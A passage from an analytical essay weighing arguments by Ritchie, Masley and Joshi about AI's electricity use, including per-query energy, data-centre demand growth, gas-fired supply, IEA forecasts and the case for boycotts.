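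Hausfather called the chatbot figures that Ritchie and Masley had used "basically right" but "increasingly divorced from how AI is actually being used today". That is a fair judgement of the 2025 articles. Ritchie had added the exception for heavy agent users before Hausfather wrote, but her best-known figure is still the 0.3 Wh for a simple question, which is a poor guide to the energy used when someone gives work to an agent.

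### Marginal and attributed energy

Ritchie's tool compared the marginal energy of a chatbot question with the attributed energy of streaming until Chris Preist objected in February 2026. In a comment on Ritchie's post, he likened the shared network to a public swimming pool. If the average swim has a carbon footprint of 3 kg, he wrote, nobody believes one more swimmer adds 3 kg to the pool's emissions.

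On 22 February Ritchie replaced her figure of 18 to 20 Wh for an hour of streaming with about 0.2 Wh, made up of 0.03 Wh for Netflix's servers and 0.18 Wh for sending the data. She shows the home router separately and notes that most people leave theirs on anyway.

Ritchie described Google's figure as marginal, but it is an average. Google divided all the energy its Gemini servers used, including idle ones, by the number of questions. Asking one fewer question would not switch off an idle machine, so it would save slightly less energy than the average. Idle machines account for only 0.02 of the 0.24 Wh, which is too little to affect any of her comparisons with household appliances.

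For streaming, though, the choice of method determines which activity appears to use more energy. On marginal energy alone, one chatbot question, at 0.3 Wh, uses more energy than an hour of Netflix. When each also includes a share of fixed energy use, a question takes about 0.6 Wh and an hour of Netflix takes up to 20 Wh, as much as 33 questions. Preist thought the 20 Wh figure was out of date even as a share of the network's energy, because the same equipment now carries far more data.

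## Do small queries matter if the industry's total demand keeps growing?

Most of Ketan Joshi's August 2025 essay does not depend on the figures for a single query being wrong. Joshi accepted that one person asking a chatbot questions uses less energy than heating food or driving a car. He objected that the harm to the climate comes from total use, which was rising. Google's energy use grew twice as fast in 2024 as in the year before, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had all overshot their climate targets. He argued that if AI had almost no impact, these companies' energy use should be shrinking.

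Joshi also distrusted percentages, because even SUVs look acceptable when compared with a large enough total. When people told him that data centres use only a few percent of the world's energy, he asked what percentage would be a problem. He wrote that nobody ever answered. Ritchie's articles don't specify a percentage either.

Ritchie shared Joshi's view that total demand matters, and had said so before his essay appeared. In May 2025 she wrote that AI's overall energy demand is a problem, and on 21 August she repeated this in the summary at the top of her update, adding that managing the growth would be a challenge "particularly at a local level". She does not appear to have answered Joshi directly since, but Masley did in a comment under the essay.

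### How much of the growth comes from chat?

In 2025 Masley put ChatGPT's traffic at a billion messages a day. At 0.3 Wh each:

1 billion × 0.3 Wh × 365 days = about 0.11 TWh a year

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh that year, about 1,400 times as much. The growth is also far too large for simple questions to explain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, or about 52 TWh. Electricity use in data centres of all kinds rose by 17%, or about 70 TWh, so the AI-focused ones accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase. This supports Joshi's suspicion that AI was driving up the companies' totals. But Ritchie's generous estimate for all the world's chatbot questions is 3.65 TWh a year, which would be only 7% of the 52 TWh even if every question had been new in 2025.

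Joshi thought companies were creating much of the demand themselves. He had no figures, but he was willing to bet that a large part of text generation, possibly most, happens without anyone clearly intending it. Google adds a generated paragraph to search results, and other companies put AI buttons in their software that are hard to switch off. Ritchie made a similar guess nine months later, when she tried to explain the 98% of AI's electricity that chatbot questions don't use. If they are right, users have little control over most of AI's energy use, which is a reason to look at companies rather than individuals' habits.

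### New demand and the rebound effect

Joshi objected to comparing chatbots with kettles and televisions, arguing that AI either creates new demand or replaces something more efficient. He wrote that a sum done by a chatbot takes several million times as much energy as one done on a calculator. That is a good reason to use a calculator, but a calculator uses so little energy that the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the chatbot's footprint. The same is true of the ratio between ChatGPT and a Google search.

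Ritchie's November 2024 article compared the expected growth in data centres' electricity use with the growth from electric cars and heating. A commenter replied that electric cars and heating are supposed to replace petrol and gas, and asked which fossil fuels AI replaces.

Electric cars add to electricity demand, but by Ritchie's own figures they use less energy than the petrol cars they replace. She says 2.4 kWh will drive an electric car eight miles, or 300 Wh a mile, while a petrol car uses about 1,000 Wh a mile. The forecast she used had electric vehicles adding 854 TWh of electricity demand by 2030. If every electric mile replaced a petrol one, that would avoid more than 2,800 TWh of petrol use. The same forecast had data centres adding 223 TWh, with no such saving. Her comparison of data centres with air conditioning is fairer, since air conditioning is mostly new demand too.

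AI might still save energy in other ways. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is 3% of the world's final energy use and far more than data centres consume. But the estimate assumes that industry overcomes the barriers to using AI more widely. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, which could cancel the saving.

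Two readers of Ritchie's August 2025 update raised the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. One compared AI to electric lighting, which became efficient and cheap and then spread everywhere. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford had already applied the idea to AI in January 2025 in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, which noted that much of the debate was about direct effects such as data centres' energy and water use.

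The IEA's figures fit this pattern. It says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all AI work had become ten times more efficient, it would take 15 times as much work to produce that increase. The number of active users only tripled, so the rest must have come from people doing more with AI, companies running more of it without users asking for it, or more energy-intensive tasks. The IEA says video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text.

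It is harder to say how much of this growth is a rebound. A rebound includes only growth that happened because AI became cheaper to run, and people also use AI more because the models have improved. The use of agents has probably grown for both reasons. Agents need capable models, and few people could afford to have an agent re-read a long conversation at every step if each token still cost what it did a few years ago.

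Ritchie's November 2024 article cited the years 2010 to 2018, when data centres' computing grew far faster than their energy use. Energy use stayed almost flat because the energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 84%, which roughly offset the growth in demand. In the same article, Ritchie said she did not expect efficiency to keep up with demand for AI, and in 2025 it didn't.

Other readers asked about the mining and manufacturing behind the hardware. One argued that these could be a small part of a data centre's lifetime impact and still be large in any one year, because the industry is growing fast and replaces its equipment quickly. Ritchie has published no estimate of the industry's total impact from mining and manufacturing. In August 2025 she reported a life-cycle assessment, which normally includes manufacturing, by the French company Mistral AI. It found emissions of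 about 1 gram of CO2 per page of generated text, though she complained that the method was not very transparent. At that rate, generating ten pages a day would add about 3.7 kg a year, or 0.05% of a Briton's footprint. This answers the readers' question for one user, but an average per page does not show how much the whole industry emits while it is expanding.

### Clean power and new gas plants

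Joshi's main climate argument was that clean electricity used for AI can't replace coal and gas. Suppose a country builds wind farms that generate 10 TWh a year. If demand stays the same, its coal and gas plants can generate about 10 TWh less. But if new data centres use the 10 TWh, those plants keep generating as much as before. Joshi thought this was already happening in the United States, where monthly electricity demand had set records for 16 months and peak emissions in 2025 were higher than in any of the previous four years.

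Google signs long-term contracts to buy electricity from clean energy projects, such as wind farms, and counts them when it calculates its emissions. Ritchie explained in August 2025 that this electricity doesn't necessarily reach Google's data centres, but that the contracts are meant to help fund cleaner power for the grid. Joshi is right if the projects would have been built without Google, but if a project exists only because Google paid for it, the new supply offsets some or all of the new demand.

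Ireland is the clearest example. An Irish reader commented in 2024 that data centres seemed to be wiping out much of the country's progress on wind energy, and was disappointed that Ritchie had not taken the effect more seriously. In *Oh I’m using more energy*, Belshaw quotes a report he worked on for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which found that data centres absorbed all of Ireland's additional wind generation between 2017 and 2023. Belshaw also thinks that AI has encouraged the building of renewables, so some of those wind farms may have been built because of data centres. But unless nearly all of them were, data centres still increased the amount of fossil fuel Ireland burned. Most of the growth in data centres' electricity use also came before the AI boom, so it is evidence about data centres in general.

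New fossil-fuel plants are a more direct problem. Joshi listed the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, three gas plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana and 1.4 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of entirely fossil-fuelled capacity that Oracle had announced. Residents in Virginia had defeated a plan for a 3.5 GW gas plant to supply another data centre.

The IEA has since estimated that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers there are turning to gas because grid connections take too long. To keep the supply reliable, they need to build 30% to 70% more capacity than a data centre uses. If the IEA's range refers to installed capacity, the plants could steadily supply about 9 to 21 GW, or 80 to 180 TWh a year. That would be 8% to 19% of the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. The estimate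 is uncertain because gas turbines are scarce and developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects.

Gas also supplies data centres through the grid. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* reports that, according to the IEA, gas is the largest source of electricity for American data centres and will provide most of their additional supply until the end of the decade, with renewables second. In China the main source is coal. Worldwide, however, Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* reports that the IEA expects renewables to meet half of the growth in data centres' demand.

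In July 2026, Ritchie wrote in Our World in Data that the source of AI's electricity arguably matters more than the amount. This brings her closer to Joshi, but she treats the two as separate questions. Joshi argues that the amount helps determine the source, because demand that grows faster than the grid pushes companies towards gas. The IEA's explanation for the on-site plants supports his argument.

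The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be about 2% of global electricity emissions. Whether 2% is small depends on what happens to other emissions. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to the agency's latest annual outlook. If so, data centres' emissions would be doubling while the total needs to fall.

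### How the forecasts changed

Ritchie's first article, in November 2024, was subtitled "The International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks we should all chill out a bit." It was based on a forecast that data centres would cause only 3% of the growth in the world's electricity demand. In her May 2026 article, the forecast share was 9%. The two forecasts cover different periods, but that doesn't explain the increase.

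| | November 2024 article | May 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to 2030 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Growth in data centres' demand | 223 TWh | 460 TWh |
| Average growth per year | 32 TWh | 92 TWh |
| Share of growth in world demand | 3% | 9% |

The expected yearly growth in data centres' electricity use almost tripled. Their use actually grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, nearly a third of the total growth over seven years in the earlier forecast. In that forecast, air conditioning grew by about 100 TWh a year, so data centres are now expected to grow almost as fast as a source of demand that Ritchie had described as much more important. She had warned in 2024 that the forecast could be wrong, noting that the IEA had badly underestimated solar power and electric cars.

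The forecast has been steadier since. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, notes that the figure for 2030 rose only from 945 TWh to 950 TWh in the 2026 edition. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity, twice the share in 2025. The IEA's high and low scenarios for 2030 are each within about 100 TWh of its main forecast. Ritchie explained that the range is this narrow because data centres take years to build and the supply of chips and power limits how many can open. After 2030 the scenarios diverge, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its main forecast.

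Even the current total is uncertain. In July 2026 Ritchie compared the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 with 788 TWh from the research company S&P Global. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which uses perhaps 150 to 200 TWh, but excluding it still leaves a gap of at least 100 TWh. She noted that some people consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI's growth.

### A local problem or a national one?

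Ritchie's main concern throughout has been local grids. In 2024 she gave the example of Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that Microsoft had agreed to help reopen. The plant used to generate about 7.2 TWh a year, which is a lot for one company and its local grid but only 0.2% of American electricity. She also pointed out that data centres take much less time to build than power plants. In 2026 she added that kettles or washing machines would cause the same trouble if all the world's were plugged in in a handful of places.

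Data centres already use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Some recent estimates for Virginia are as high as 40%, though Ritchie considers them less certain.

Joshi agreed that data centres cause local problems, including air pollution and higher bills, but thought the effects were now visible across whole states and countries. Ritchie's own figures support him for the United States. She reported that data centres could account for as much as half of the country's growth in electricity demand to 2030, because companies are building most of them there and other demand is growing slowly. In its 2025 report, the IEA expected data centres to account for almost half of demand growth in the United States, more than half in Japan and up to a fifth in Malaysia.

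Higher demand can raise or lower electricity bills. The IEA says that data centres can lower prices when a grid has spare capacity, because they spread its fixed costs over more electricity. But if supply is tight, they can force expensive new investment. The effect on households also depends on how regulators divide the cost.

### Who should act?

Joshi thought figures for single queries served a political purpose. Oil companies had popularised the "carbon footprint" to make customers feel responsible for emissions, and he thought AI companies were using small footprints to a similar end, by reassuring customers instead of blaming them. He wrote that Anthropic, when pressed for more information about its energy use, offered Masley's post. This is a fair complaint about Anthropic, since a blogger's estimate is no substitute for a company's own data, but it does not make the estimate wrong.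 Ritchie had also been asking companies for better data since 2024.

MIT Technology Review complained in May 2025 that comparisons with bigger polluters "dodge the point", because governments and companies are planning a much larger energy system around AI. Masley replied that such comparisons matter because the climate movement has limited time. He also wrote that AI is bad for local environments and that future AI "will be a problem", so he did not think the small impact of each query settled the matter.

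Joshi doubted that the climate movement was wasting its time on chatbots. He had found no organisation or prominent environmentalist telling people off for using ChatGPT, and some campaign groups used AI themselves. In a footnote he admitted that plenty of individuals did criticise users, especially on the social network Bluesky. Ritchie had these people in mind when she wrote that many users felt guilty or judged. Joshi's point weakens Masley's claim about the movement's priorities more than it weakens Ritchie's advice to worried readers.

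Joshi boycotts generative AI and encourages others to do the same. He conceded that this saves very little carbon, but thought most people who boycott it do so because they don't want to add to the user numbers of an industry they consider unethical. Comparing a query's energy use with a kettle's doesn't address that reason. A reader of Ritchie's May 2025 article made the related point that companies take people's use of AI as a sign of demand for more of it.

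A boycott could plausibly reduce energy use by discouraging investment. The IEA says that technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centres themselves, so the pace of building depends partly on whether investors expect AI to make money. If enough users left, investors might become more cautious, which could save far more electricity than those users' questions would have used. Ritchie's statement that skipping five questions a day makes no difference leaves out this effect. But neither Joshi nor the reader estimated how many people would have to leave, and one person with a free account has almost no effect on revenue. Boycotters would also have to give up Google's search engine to avoid its AI summaries.
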